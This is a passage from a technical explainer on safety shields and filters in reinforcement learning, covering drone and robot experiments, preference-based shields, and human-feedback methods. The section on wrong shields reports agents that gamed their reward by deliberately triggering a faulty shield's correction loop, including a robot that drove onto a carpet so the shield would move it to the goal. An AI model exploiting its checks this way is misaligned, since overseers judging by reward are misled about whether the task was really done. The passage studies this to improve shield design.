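Q-learning converges to the best policy in a finite Markov decision process, given enough exploration and a suitable learning rate. Alshiekh and colleagues show that it still converges with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. A pre-shield removes some actions from some states. A post-shield changes where some actions lead, so in our example "east" has the same effect as "north". In both cases, each remaining action still leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.

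This argument works only if the shield stays the same over time. A shield may pick substitute actions at random, but the probabilities must stay constant. The adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues break this condition whenever they update.

The agent must also have access to anything the shield stores in memory. For example, the water-tank shield keeps track of how recently the valve switched. If an agent observes only the water level, the command "close" will sometimes work and sometimes fail for no reason the agent can observe.

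The agent converges to the best policy that the shield allows, which may earn less than the best policy overall. For example, a shield that limits crash risk to 3 per cent forbids the earlier shortcut between two buildings, which carried a 5 per cent risk but still gained about two points per flight on average. The agent never gains those points, however long it trains. Whether this is a real loss depends on whether the penalty of 10 reflects how bad a crash is. If engineers set the penalty too low, they may actually prefer the shielded route.

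### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster. In the water tank, both kinds of agent found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance.

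One of the grid worlds also provides some evidence on the credit problem. A robot had to visit two regions while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. The agent that submitted three ranked actions and did not penalize rejected ones found the best route. Agents that submitted only one action, or penalized rejected ones, settled on worse routes. Part of the advantage may come from extra updates, since an agent that submits three ranked actions can update up to four table entries after a single move.

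### A hostile drone and a windy city

In the first of two more recent experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for each step. The researchers computed a pre-shield that gave an absolute guarantee by assuming the second drone was trying to cause a collision. They trained agents with and without the shield and averaged the results over five runs.

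The shielded agent never violated the specification and learned the task in a fraction of the time. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward. Könighofer and colleagues say the shielded agent learned faster because avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task. The shield kept the agent from colliding with the other drone, so the agent only had to learn the delivery route.

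In the second experiment, the danger came from wind. Each cell had its own wind direction, and the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone that way. The pre-shields looked 20 steps ahead and limited the risk of a crash to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The agents learned the following routes:

| Shield | Learned route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings | Most violations; lower reward than with limits of 0.03 or 0.05 |
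| Limit of 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, but slightly further from them | Fewer violations, faster learning and the highest rewards |
| Limit of 0 | The longest path, all the way around a building | Fewest violations; lower final reward |

Two of the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one, even though it could have flown the same routes. A shield cannot create a better policy, so the difference must come from how the agents learned and explored. The unshielded agent may have settled on the narrow path before finding a better one, and random moves do more harm there because they can end in a crash. The shields ruled out the riskiest routes, leaving the agent fewer options to search. With the limit at 0, however, the shield also ruled out the good route between the buildings.

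The risk limit changes the drone's whole flight as well as individual moves. A drone that flies all the way around a building may never attempt a forbidden action, so an observer would see the shield's effect but no intervention.

Pranger and Könighofer found a similar pattern in two other grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. When shielded with a risk limit of 0.01 or 0.001, it reached a high reward early and fell in only a few times. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the other, the agent had to get past a patrolling adversary, and the unshielded agent never learned an effective way to avoid being caught, unlike the unshielded agent in the earlier two-drone experiment.

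All these environments are small simulations, and shielding is still rare in practice. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this partly to a lack of software. Tempest, the only tool they know of that computes shields for probabilistic environments, did not connect easily to the Python programs most researchers use to train agents, and users had to describe the environment in a specialised modelling language. Their 2026 toolkit, tempestpy, connects Tempest to Python and writes the model automatically for a set of grid worlds. For other environments, users still have to build the model themselves, and the toolkit can handle only small state spaces.

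### Does a filter lower final performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not make an agent worse at its task, though engineers often assume it does. If the filter is perfect, blocking every unsafe action and no safe ones, an agent that trains and operates behind it can do as well as the best policy that never fails, but not necessarily as well as the best policy of any kind.

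A perfect filter leaves the behaviour of safe policies unchanged and makes every other policy safe. The agent can therefore produce the same range of safe behaviour with or without the filter, so the best safe result is the same.

Real filters are imperfect, so the researchers also ran tests with a simulated car. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled area. One of the two filters simulated each proposed action and then an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. The other used a neural network to estimate whether the action was safe.

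The filter that checked for a safe stop prevented every violation in all five training runs of each task. The neural network filter made some mistakes but still allowed fewer violations than two methods without a filter. In the goal task, both filtered agents matched the final performance of a standard unfiltered algorithm, *soft actor-critic*. In the circle task, the agent with the stopping check learned faster and earned more reward. According to Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, this may be because fast driving near a wall leads to many crashes during exploration, so the filter prevents more wasted training than in the goal task.

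These results support using filters that block little more than they have to. An overly cautious filter can remove good policies, as the limit of 0 did in the windy city. Adding a filter only after training can also lower performance. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a post-shield may force the agent into safe but inferior behaviour in dangerous situations. For example, a drone that trained without a shield might head straight for the forbidden gap and have to turn back there. If it had trained with the shield, it could have learned to go around from the start.

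*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes an agent that learns to "cooperate with the filter". The agent experiences the consequences of the filter's interventions during training and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. The method therefore requires the same filter during training and afterwards.

### What happens when the shield comes off?

A shielded agent can finish training without an accident. This is little evidence that it would be safe without the shield, which may have prevented accidents without teaching the agent to avoid them. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise notes that guarantees apply to the filtered actions, so they do not cover the policy on its own.

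Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained three simulated robots behind a filter that corrected unsafe actions, then tested them without it in 300 episodes. The robots started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side, crossing paths among four obstacles. Robots trained with soft actor-critic reached all their goals but collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes. The setting was deliberately difficult, so this is not a typical accident rate, but it shows how much an agent can come to depend on its filter.

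Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes, one of which is action aliasing. The filter corrected dangerous proposals, so the critic learned to value them as highly as the safe actions that replaced them. To avoid this, the researchers switched to the algorithm implicit Q-learning and trained it only on the actions the robots had executed. Collisions fell to 8 per cent of episodes.

The other cause is that the filter kept the robots away from near-collisions, so they had no data on how to get out of one. When the researchers tested the same policies with 16 robots, which made close encounters much more common, every episode included a collision, regardless of the algorithm.

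To solve this, they generated artificial situations in which robots were close to an obstacle, a wall or each other and moving towards it. The filter calculated a safe action for each, and the policy learned to imitate these actions. The robots never had to enter these situations during training. Combined with implicit Q-learning, this method eliminated collisions in the three-robot test, although the robots reached only 93.4 per cent of their goals. With 16 robots, 7 per cent of episodes still included a collision.

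The researchers also flew up to five real drones at a time without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. The researchers prove a limit on the probability of a collision, but the proof applies only to robots that can change velocity instantly and assumes that training covers the situations they will meet. For robots with momentum, such as these drones, the evidence for safety comes mainly from the tests.

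A simpler approach is to reward the agent for proposing safe actions while the filter is on. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combined a filter with such a reward to train a humanoid robot, which then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. In simulations by Gadipudi and colleagues, the method worked well for a single robot, with collisions in at most 4 per cent of episodes. In the difficult crossing with three robots, it reduced collisions from 98.3 to 44 per cent, but the robots reached only 11.4 per cent of their goals. The reward discouraged them from approaching obstacles or each other, and they couldn't cross the circle without doing so.

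## How can human preferences be built into a shield?

Engineers wrote the rules for all the shields described so far, but people who live or work near a robot often have requests too. A resident might want a delivery drone to stay north of her house, and a parent might want a cleaning robot to keep a metre away from a baby. A shield can enforce such a request as strictly as a safety rule, or drop it whenever following it would slow the robot down. The designs researchers have tried differ mainly in how much performance the agent has to give up to meet a request.

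Ordinary shields already leave some room for preferences, because when a post-shield blocks an unsafe action, any safe substitute satisfies the specification. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) pick the substitute closest to the original action and note that choosing the best one is still an open problem. A user's preference could decide between the safe substitutes without weakening the safety guarantee. But it would then matter only when the agent chose an unsafe action, which a well-trained agent may rarely do. Angelopoulos and colleagues also replace safe actions based on the preference.

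### The preference shield, line by line

The robot in the study by Angelopoulos and colleagues uses Q-learning to find its way across a grid to a goal cell. Beforehand, the user places the obstacles, chooses the goal and picks one of four preferences: pass obstacles clockwise, pass them anticlockwise, keep to the north of the map, or keep to the south. The shield uses this choice to work out a single preferred action for each cell. At every step until the robot arrives, the program then does the following:

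1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The shield lists the safe actions, meaning those that do not lead into an unsafe state.
3. If the proposal is on the list, it becomes the candidate. If not, the shield picks a random action from the list as the candidate.
4. If the preferred action is on the list and its Q-value is at least as high as the candidate's, it replaces the candidate.
5. If the resulting action differs from the agent's proposal, the robot gives a contrastive explanation, such as "the robot selected north because, if it had selected south, ...".
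6. The robot carries out the action, and the agent receives the reward and the new state.

The safety check in step 2 covers only the next move. That is enough on a grid where obstacles stand still and every move goes as planned, but a car near a cliff would need an earlier check.

Step 5 covers slightly fewer cases than the accompanying description. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that the robot also gives an explanation when it cannot take the preferred action. But if an obstacle blocks the preferred action and the agent's own proposal goes ahead, the action has not changed, so step 5 produces no explanation.

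The journal version, *What is behind the curtain?* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2025), calls the mechanism Preference Shielding.

Step 4 determines how much influence the user has. Suppose our drone's user prefers north. In the current cell, the table's entries are 3 for north, 5 for east and 1 for south, and a building stands to the west.

| Agent's proposal | Candidate | Comparison | Action taken |
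|---|---|---|---|
| South, as an exploratory move | South | 3 is at least 1 | North |
| East, as the greedy choice | East | 3 is less than 5 | East |
| East, when north is also worth 5 | East | 5 is at least 5 | North |
| West, into the building | North, east or south at random | North beats south but not east | North two times in three, otherwise east |

A greedy choice is by definition the action with the highest entry, so

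Q(s, greedy) ≥ Q(s, preferred)

The shield replaces it only if

Q(s, preferred) ≥ Q(s, greedy)

The two entries must be equal for both to be true, so when the greedy choice is safe, the preference just breaks ties. It has other effects only when the agent explores or proposes an unsafe action.

Suppose the agent explores on 10 per cent of its moves, choosing evenly among four safe directions with different values, and the preferred direction has the second-highest value. The shield then changes the move only when the agent picks one of the two directions with lower values, which happens on half of the exploratory moves, or 5 per cent of all moves. If the preferred direction has the lowest value of the four, the shield never changes the move.

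Ties are most common at the start of training, when all entries are zero. On the first visit to any cell, the drone therefore takes the preferred direction if it is safe. If the move earns the usual −1, the entry for north drops to −0.5, and the drone then tries the other directions, which are still at 0, before north ties with them again.

Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the shield on after exploration ends, to make the robot more likely to follow the preference. By then, the shield can apply the preference only when the top-rated actions tie or the robot proposes an unsafe one. If a drone's target lies to the northeast across open sky, flying north first is exactly as good as flying east first, so following a preference for north loses no reward. But the drone's table holds estimates, and if it lists 4.39 for north and 4.40 for east, the drone will fly east.

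Designers could fix this by accepting the preferred action whenever its table entry is within a small margin δ of the candidate's. If the table is accurate, the agent then loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, following the user's preference could lower the expected return by up to 1 point, the same as one extra move.

### How an early preference can become permanent

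Comparing Q-values is meant to stop the preference from harming the task. This works only if the Q-values in the table are accurate, and the preference itself can prevent errors in them from being corrected.

Suppose the drone visits a new cell near the target. All four entries are 0, so it flies north, as the user prefers. The route works, and after a few flights the entry for north rises to 3. Flying east would be worth 5, but the drone has never tried it, so its entry is still 0. A greedy agent picks north. An exploring agent sometimes proposes east, but the shield sends the drone north again because north has the higher entry. If the agent updates only the action it carries out, the entry for east stays at 0 and the drone never discovers the better route.

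The proof that Q-learning still converges behind a shield does not rule this out, because it applies only to a fixed shield, and the preference shield's responses depend on a table that keeps changing.

Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can restrict exploration and leave the agent with an inferior policy. They argue that theirs is more flexible because it always offers a feasible alternative when the preferred action is not possible. This keeps the robot from getting stuck, but it does not help an agent that has a feasible preferred action and never tries anything else. One remedy would be to skip step 4 on some exploratory moves. The safety check in step 3 would still apply, so the exploration would not be dangerous.

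### What the preferences did to the reward

Angelopoulos and colleagues also compared how quickly the robot accumulated reward under each of the four preferences and without a shield. With the north or clockwise preference, it collected more reward than the unshielded robot, which incurred more penalties early on. With the south or anticlockwise preference, its reward grew more slowly.

They attribute the difference to the position of the goal. Some preferences led the robot towards it and reduced errors, while others sent it on detours. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a preference for north or clockwise works in general, and the order might well be reversed on a map with the goal in the south. A preference gives the agent a hint about where to search first, and the user may not know whether the hint is good.

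The two slower curves also show that the preferences slowed learning despite the condition on Q-values. The condition gives little protection early in training because the table contains little information. Angelopoulos and colleagues accept the slower learning, since speed is not the only concern when the aim is to make a robot easier to understand.

### Adjusting a safety distance to people's ratings

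A preferred direction is either available in a cell or not, but other preferences are a matter of degree, such as how far a robot should stay from people. The lecture *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction* (Linard, 2022) distinguishes *objective safety*, which can be measured from accident records, from *perceived safety*, which is how risky a system seems to a person. The two can differ, and the distance people keep from a robot varies with the type of robot and the task, so engineers cannot look up one correct distance. Linard considers building perceived safety into the reward function or the shield.

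In *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022) build human preferences into a shield through an adjustable parameter that controls how cautious it is. They argue that formal methods usually restrict an agent too much because these methods assume that the environment is trying to cause an accident. In their approach, an inner loop trains the agent with the current shield. An outer loop shows people examples of the agent's behaviour, collects their ratings and adjusts the parameter.

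A co-author sets out the calculation in the lecture slides *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback* (Pek, 2022). The program stores the parameter as a normal distribution rather than a single value, which also shows how uncertain the value is. A second normal distribution describes what people seem to want.

Suppose the parameter is the minimum distance to people, and both distributions start with a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation σ of 0.2 metres. People rate the examples on a five-point scale. "Fine" corresponds to the current mean. The most extreme ratings lie 5σ/2 = 0.5 metres away from it, and if we space the scale evenly, the ratings in between lie 0.25 metres away. "Unsafe" has to increase a distance, so it stands for 1.25 metres and "very unsafe" for 1.5. (In Pek's main example, the parameter is a limit on engine power, so the signs are the other way round.)

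Four people answer "very unsafe", "unsafe", "unsafe" and "fine". These ratings become 1.5, 1.25, 1.25 and 1, with a mean of 1.25 metres and a variance of 0.031. This is the new estimate of what people want. The program draws n samples from it and uses Bayesian inference to combine them with the shield's current distribution:

new variance = 1 / (n/σ² + 1/σ₀²)

new mean = new variance × (n · x̄/σ² + μ₀/σ₀²)

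Here μ₀ and σ₀² are the shield's current mean and variance, x̄ is the mean of the samples, and σ² is the variance of people's preferences. With four samples that average 1.25 metres, n/σ² is 128 and 1/σ₀² is 25. The new mean is (128 × 1.25 + 25 × 1) / 153, or about 1.21 metres, and the standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.08. The agent then trains with the wider distance, and people rate new examples. This repeats until the distribution hardly changes between rounds.

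The choice of n, the number of samples, needs some care because it effectively sets how quickly the shield follows its raters. With 40 samples instead of four, the mean would move to almost 1.25 metres and the standard deviation would shrink to 0.03, although the program would still have only four people's ratings.

Averaging also hides disagreement. If two people answer "very unsafe" and two answer "very safe", the estimate stays at 1 metre, a distance that none of the four called fine. The variance grows, so the estimate becomes less certain, but the program cannot set a different distance for each person.

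Marta and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated lunar lander, where unsafe behaviour meant using more than 85 per cent of the main engine's power. Simulated raters supplied the feedback. The parameter converged to the best value, and the agent learned better with the shield than without it. When up to half of the feedback was random, the parameter still converged but needed more training episodes.

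They then ran two user studies with a simulated mobile robot that had to reach its goals without running into people. The framework converged to policies that people perceived as safe, and it could collect feedback on several policies at once. The studies support the claim that ratings can set a shield's parameter, but the method optimised perceived safety, so the results are not evidence that the robot would have fewer accidents. The test with random feedback is easier than some real situations, because random errors tend to cancel out. If most people underestimate how long a robot takes to stop, their errors won't cancel out, even with more ratings.

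Ratings can also make a shield less strict. In our example, a run of "very safe" answers would shorten the distance. An engineer using this method for a robot that could injure someone should therefore set a minimum distance that ratings cannot reduce.

*Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2021) describes a related way to adjust a safety filter. The paper derives a safety value function from flawed and failed demonstrations. Users rank behaviour by how safe they think it is, and their rankings determine how strict the filter is for each of them.

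### Rules from people who watched a robot fail

Ratings can only adjust a rule that engineers have already chosen. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) asked people without technical training to write the rules themselves. The robot in their study asks for help only after it fails, so nobody has to supervise its training.

The robot works in a simulated kitchen and has learned its tasks in a slightly different one. In the first task it has to make a salad, but the sliced tomato it relies on is missing and only a whole tomato is left. In the second, it has to bake a cake without wheat flour, although there is almond flour. In the third, it has to deliver coffee and gets stuck on a carpet. The program turns people's answers into three kinds of shield:

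- A *refinement* replaces the failing action with a sequence of other actions, such as fetching a tomato and chopping it.
- An *alternative item* keeps the action but changes its object, for example from wheat flour to almond flour.
- A *forbidden action* removes moves from the list of options, such as any move onto a carpet.

The agent then trains again with the new shield, in order to find the best policy under the changed conditions.

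The researchers recruited 28 people online, most of whom had little or no programming experience. For each task, the participants explained in their own words why the robot had failed and suggested a rule to prevent the failure.

| Task | Understood the failure | Gave a valid repair |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 79% | 71% |
| Cake | 71% | 61% |
| Coffee | 82% | 61% |

On average, 77 per cent of participants understood each failure. Seventeen of the 28 understood all three, and two understood none. Van Waveren and colleagues report an average of 67 per cent for valid repairs, although the three rates they list average 64. Participants also tried to build their rules from visual programming blocks, but even those who had written a correct rule in words struggled.

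Valid repairs made retraining much easier. In the salad task, the agent learned 30 per cent faster with the shield than without one. In the cake task, it needed 104 episodes on average with the shield, but could not reliably learn the task in 500 episodes without it. In the coffee task, it needed 24 episodes with the shield and never succeeded without it, because the reward contained no penalty for getting stuck. When the researchers added such a penalty, the unshielded agent learned the task, but took 25 per cent more episodes and made less stable progress.

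The researchers wrote the correct shields from valid answers, so these experiments do not test a fully automatic system, which would have to deal with the third of answers that were wrong. Van Waveren and colleagues tried to detect the wrong answers by grouping answers that used similar words, since correct answers tend to resemble each other. This sorted 83 per cent of the answers correctly, but it placed 11 of the 29 wrong answers among the correct ones. They suggest asking several people and taking a majority vote.

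### When agents learned to trigger a wrong shield

To test the effects of bad rules, van Waveren and colleagues also built shields from wrong answers. In the salad task, one participant's rule required the robot to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. The second action failed because there were no tomato slices. This failure triggered the shield again, and the robot entered an endless loop of corrections.

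The agent learned to enter this loop on purpose rather than avoid it, because of how the researchers had set the rewards. Each step took 0.04 off the reward, and a correction counted as one step even if it consisted of several actions. Triggering the shield also ended the episode. An agent that went straight for the tomato slice therefore lost only 0.04, while one that searched for 25 steps without success lost 1 point. A correct salad earned 1 point, so a ten-step solution would have earned 0.6 overall. But the agent explored on only 10 per cent of its moves and settled on triggering the shield before it found that solution.

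In the coffee task, the wrong rule made the robot respond to the carpet by moving one tile down, one right and one up. These moves put it back on the carpet, so the shield repeated them, and the second time the robot happened to end up at the delivery point. The robot learned to head for the carpet and let the shield move it to the delivery point. It learned faster and earned more reward than with the correct shield, because a three-move correction reduced the reward no more than a single move did.

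An engineer who looked only at the reward would have preferred the wrong rule. The participant had seen one failure in one room and wrote a rule that worked there, but in a larger kitchen the same three moves could take the robot further from its goal. Van Waveren and colleagues suggest testing every new shield in a range of layouts and counting consecutive corrections to detect loops.

Each wrong shield came from a single answer, the only wrong one for its task that the robot could carry out, so the experiments cannot show how common such problems are. The problems arose because the agent received a smaller penalty for a correction than for the behaviour it replaced. In the salad task, a large penalty for each correction kept the agent from settling on the loop, but this penalty required expert knowledge, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Penalising every action within a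 correction would remove the advantage in the coffee task as well, but the agent could still receive a smaller total penalty by entering the loop and ending the episode early than by searching for a long time.

### Changing the rules while the robot runs

Van Waveren's robot has to retrain after each new rule, which is too slow for a person who wants tea instead of coffee this morning. In the Transparent Matrix Overlay system of Brawer and colleagues (2023), which Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss as related work, a user's instruction becomes an if-then rule that immediately changes the probabilities with which the robot picks its actions. A prohibition lowers the probability of certain actions, a permission raises it, and a transfer moves it from one action to another. For example, if a kitchen robot would stir the oatmeal with probability 0.8, a transfer could move that probability to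 telling the user how to stir it.

The user can remove the overlay later because it leaves the learned policy unchanged. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the system reduced the number of corrections users had to make. Unlike a shield computed from a safety game, however, it adjusts behaviour without checking where an action could lead several steps later.

Corsi and colleagues allow rules to change at runtime while keeping that check. Suppose residents can close any of ten rooms to a robot. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of open and closed rooms, too many to compute a shield for each if every shield takes a long time. Corsi and colleagues instead compute ten shields in advance, one per rule. When several rules apply, the combined shield allows an action only if the shield for each of those rules allows it.

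Combining shields can leave the robot with no allowed action, for example when one shield allows only north in a cell and another allows only south. The program works backwards from such cells, as in a safety game, and rules out the actions that could lead to them.

Corsi and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Preparing the shields took a few minutes. Adapting a shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds each time, while computing a new one from scratch took up to five times as long. The robot never violated the specification.

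The harder problem with people's requests is that a new rule can arrive when the robot is already in the wrong place. If a resident closes the kitchen while the robot is in it, no shield can undo the violation. Corsi and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem with obstacles by treating everything the robot cannot yet see as unsafe. Engineers could hardly treat every room that someone might close as unsafe, because the robot would have nowhere to go. They would have to give the robot some time to leave after someone closes a room.

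### Learning a reward from preferences instead

The usual way to teach an agent what people want does not involve a shield. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines it, a person defines the agent's objective and refines it during learning, so nobody has to specify it in advance. Typically, people compare two examples of behaviour, and a program looks for a reward function R that accounts for their choices. A common model of those choices is

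P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

For example, if people prefer route A to route B about 73 per cent of the time, the model gives A a reward 1 point higher than B. The agent then learns to maximise the fitted reward.

A fitted reward allows each preference to be weighed against other rewards. Suppose a resident dislikes the drone passing her balcony, and the fitted reward for passing it is −2. The drone flies past if that route saves three moves, worth 3 points, but takes the detour if it saves only one. A preference shield with an accurate table would let the drone fly past in both cases, because even a one-point advantage overrides the preference. A strict rule against passing the balcony would make it take the detour in both.

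| Method | What people provide | If the request conflicts with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Preference shield | A choice among four preferences | The action with the higher Q-value wins |
| Shield adjusted by ratings | Ratings of example behaviour | The agent has to keep the distance |
| Shield from repairs | A rule written after a failure | The agent has to follow the rule |
| Overlay | An instruction during the task | The instruction shifts the robot's choices until the user withdraws it |
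| Learned reward | Comparisons between examples | The agent weighs one against the other |

A learned reward can also cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for, and people can often tell which of two routes they prefer without being able to say why. But a learned reward offers no guarantee. If the comparisons included few balconies, the learned penalty for them may be far too low, and the agent will still act on it. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* describes an attempt to learn more from each comparison by also asking users for the reason behind their preference. Users judge examples from a learned simulation, so the agent doesn't have to do anything dangerous to collect the feedback.

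Some methods fall between rewards and rules. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues criticise converting people's feedback into rewards. Their method, Advise, treats the feedback as direct information about which actions are right. Advise resembles a preference shield in this respect, but also uses probabilities to allow for mistaken feedback.

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a simpler signal, a person pressing a stop button. A stop indicates that something is wrong but not what it is, and a cautious supervisor presses the button well before the danger. Poletti and colleagues model the probability of a stop in state s as

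P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α · C(s))

where C(s) is the total danger the supervisor expects from that state onwards, with later dangers discounted by a factor γ per step. For example, suppose α = 1 and the agent is ten steps from a hazard with a danger of 1. A supervisor with γ = 0.8 will stop it with a probability of about 10 per cent. One with γ = 0.98, who gives more weight to distant dangers, will do so with a probability of about 56 per cent.

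The agent estimates which states are dangerous from when a supervisor stops it and when the supervisor lets it continue. It then subtracts the estimated danger from its reward, so the method learns a penalty rather than a shield. In a simulation with five hazards, an agent that had interacted 100 times with a simulated supervisor collected about five times as much reward as the best agent without this feedback.

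Poletti and colleagues tested the model with 100 volunteers, who watched nine videos of an agent and indicated when they would stop it. In three of the four videos for which they report timings, at least one setting of γ gave a stopping time close to the volunteers' median, but the right setting varied between videos. An agent that assumes too low a γ will place the danger too close to where the supervisor pressed the button.

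### When is a preference a rule, and when only a wish?

Designers have to decide which requests a shield should enforce without exception. Each request they treat as a rule removes actions, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that no shield exists if no safe action remains. The practical solution is then to relax the requirements. If one resident forbids the northern route and another the southern one, a drone with only these two routes cannot deliver until someone withdraws a rule. Treating both requests as preferences lets the drone fly, and the designers can choose how to balance them.

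One test is whether the person would accept an exception for a large enough benefit. The parent who wants the robot to stay a metre from the baby probably would not, even if the robot could clean twice as fast. The resident who prefers the drone to fly north of her house might well accept a southern route during a storm. If she would accept any exception that saves the drone even one move, a preference shield fits her request. If she would accept only some exceptions, a learned reward or a shield with a margin can better represent how much benefit she requires.

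The request must also be something a shield can check. A shield can check "Never come within a metre of the baby" because it can identify the moment an agent breaks the rule. "Keep to the north where you can" is too loose for that, so engineers would have to turn it into something stricter, such as a ban on certain cells, before a safety shield could enforce it.

People's wording is an unreliable guide to their preferences, because they may say "always" when they mean "usually". In *Leveraging Non-Experts and Formal Methods to Automatically Correct Robot Failures* (van Waveren, 2022), participants state their rules with words such as "always", "never" and "if ... then". The paper describes a planned experiment in which a robot lays a table and must always put the fork to the left of the plate. The researchers would block that space, and a shield that enforced the rule literally would then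 prevent the robot from placing the fork at all. The experiment would test whether people add an exception, such as placing the fork on the right.

A single robot can handle different requests in different ways. The preference shield already does this by checking safety first, then using the user's preference to choose only among the actions that pass. The parent's one-metre limit could be a fixed rule in that check, ratings could set any extra distance, and the resident's preferred direction could be used to choose among the remaining routes.

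## Why might a shield make behaviour easier to predict, and when would it not?

People predict an agent's behaviour from a mental model of what it will do. A shield removes some of the agent's possible actions, so it should leave fewer surprises. For example, a resident who has told a drone to keep north of her house has some idea of where it will fly. Each step of this argument is plausible, but the conclusion holds only under conditions that many shields do not meet.

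### What people assume about an agent

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) draws on psychological research suggesting that people see behaviour as goal-directed and expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently. Someone who knows where a drone is going will therefore expect it to take a short route.

People also form such models of agents that are still learning. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of a Q-learning agent crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice and asked them to think aloud. Four themes recurred in their 264 statements: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety.

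A shield can make an agent easier to predict even for people who don't know about the shield, but only if it enforces rules they would assume anyway. An observer who assumes that a drone is careful will be surprised when it explores by flying at a wall, and a shield prevents that surprise. Few people would guess that the water tank's valve may not open above 93 litres, so enforcing that rule would not help most observers.

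Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no incentive to be predictable.

### How much uncertainty does a shield remove?

The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, each with probability p, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a drone is equally likely to fly in any of four directions, the entropy is 2 bits. A shield that rules out one direction lowers the entropy to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An observer's best guess is then right 33 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. In a cell where all four directions are safe, a permissive shield has no effect.

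Only an observer who knows which direction the shield has ruled out gets this modest gain. Anyone else still gives each of the three remaining directions a probability of 25 per cent, so each move is as surprising as before. They could work out the rule by watching, but it would take a while, because a drone that was free to fly west would still go ten visits in a row without doing so about 6 per cent of the time.

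Ruling out an action can also make an agent less predictable. Suppose a trained drone flies east from a certain cell 97 per cent of the time and in each of the other three directions 1 per cent of the time. Someone who has learned this pattern by watching it has 0.24 bits of uncertainty about its next move. If a resident then closes the cell to the east and the shield replaces east with a random safe direction, the other three directions become equally likely, and the uncertainty rises to 1.58 bits.

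A rule can narrow down an agent's whole route more than it narrows down a single move. On an open grid, a drone has six shortest routes to a target two cells north and two cells east. If a rule bans the cell one north and one east of the drone, only two of those routes remain. If the drone is equally likely to take any available shortest route, the ban lowers the uncertainty about its route from 2.58 bits to 1 bit.

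### When the observer chose the rule

With a preference shield, the user already knows the rule. Suppose the user prefers north, all four directions are safe, and the drone is exploring, so it proposes each direction with a probability of 25 per cent. The shield replaces the proposal with north if the table entry for north is at least as high. The outcome depends on where north ranks among the four entries:

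| Rank of north | Chance that the drone flies north | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, or all four tied | 100% | 0 bits |
| Second | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| Third | 50% | 1.5 bits |
| Lowest | 25% | 2 bits |

The user cannot see the table. If north is equally likely to have any of the four ranks, a user who always guesses north will be right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with at most 33 per cent with a safety shield that rules out one direction. The entropy is 1.55 bits, almost the same as with the safety shield, because a drone that does not fly north could still fly in any of the other three directions.

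These figures apply only to exploratory moves. Suppose the drone explores on 10 per cent of its moves, north ranks second, and the user has learned from earlier flights which direction the drone usually takes. The shield then lowers the uncertainty only from 0.50 to 0.38 bits. The shield has the most effect at the start of training, when ties are most common.

Knowing the preference can also mislead the user. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes preferences, or what a person would like an agent to do, from expectations, or what the person thinks it will do. Someone may expect a robot to vacuum at night without wanting it to. A user who asks the drone to fly north, and therefore expects it to, will be surprised whenever it flies east because the table gives east a higher value.

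### Unexplained detours

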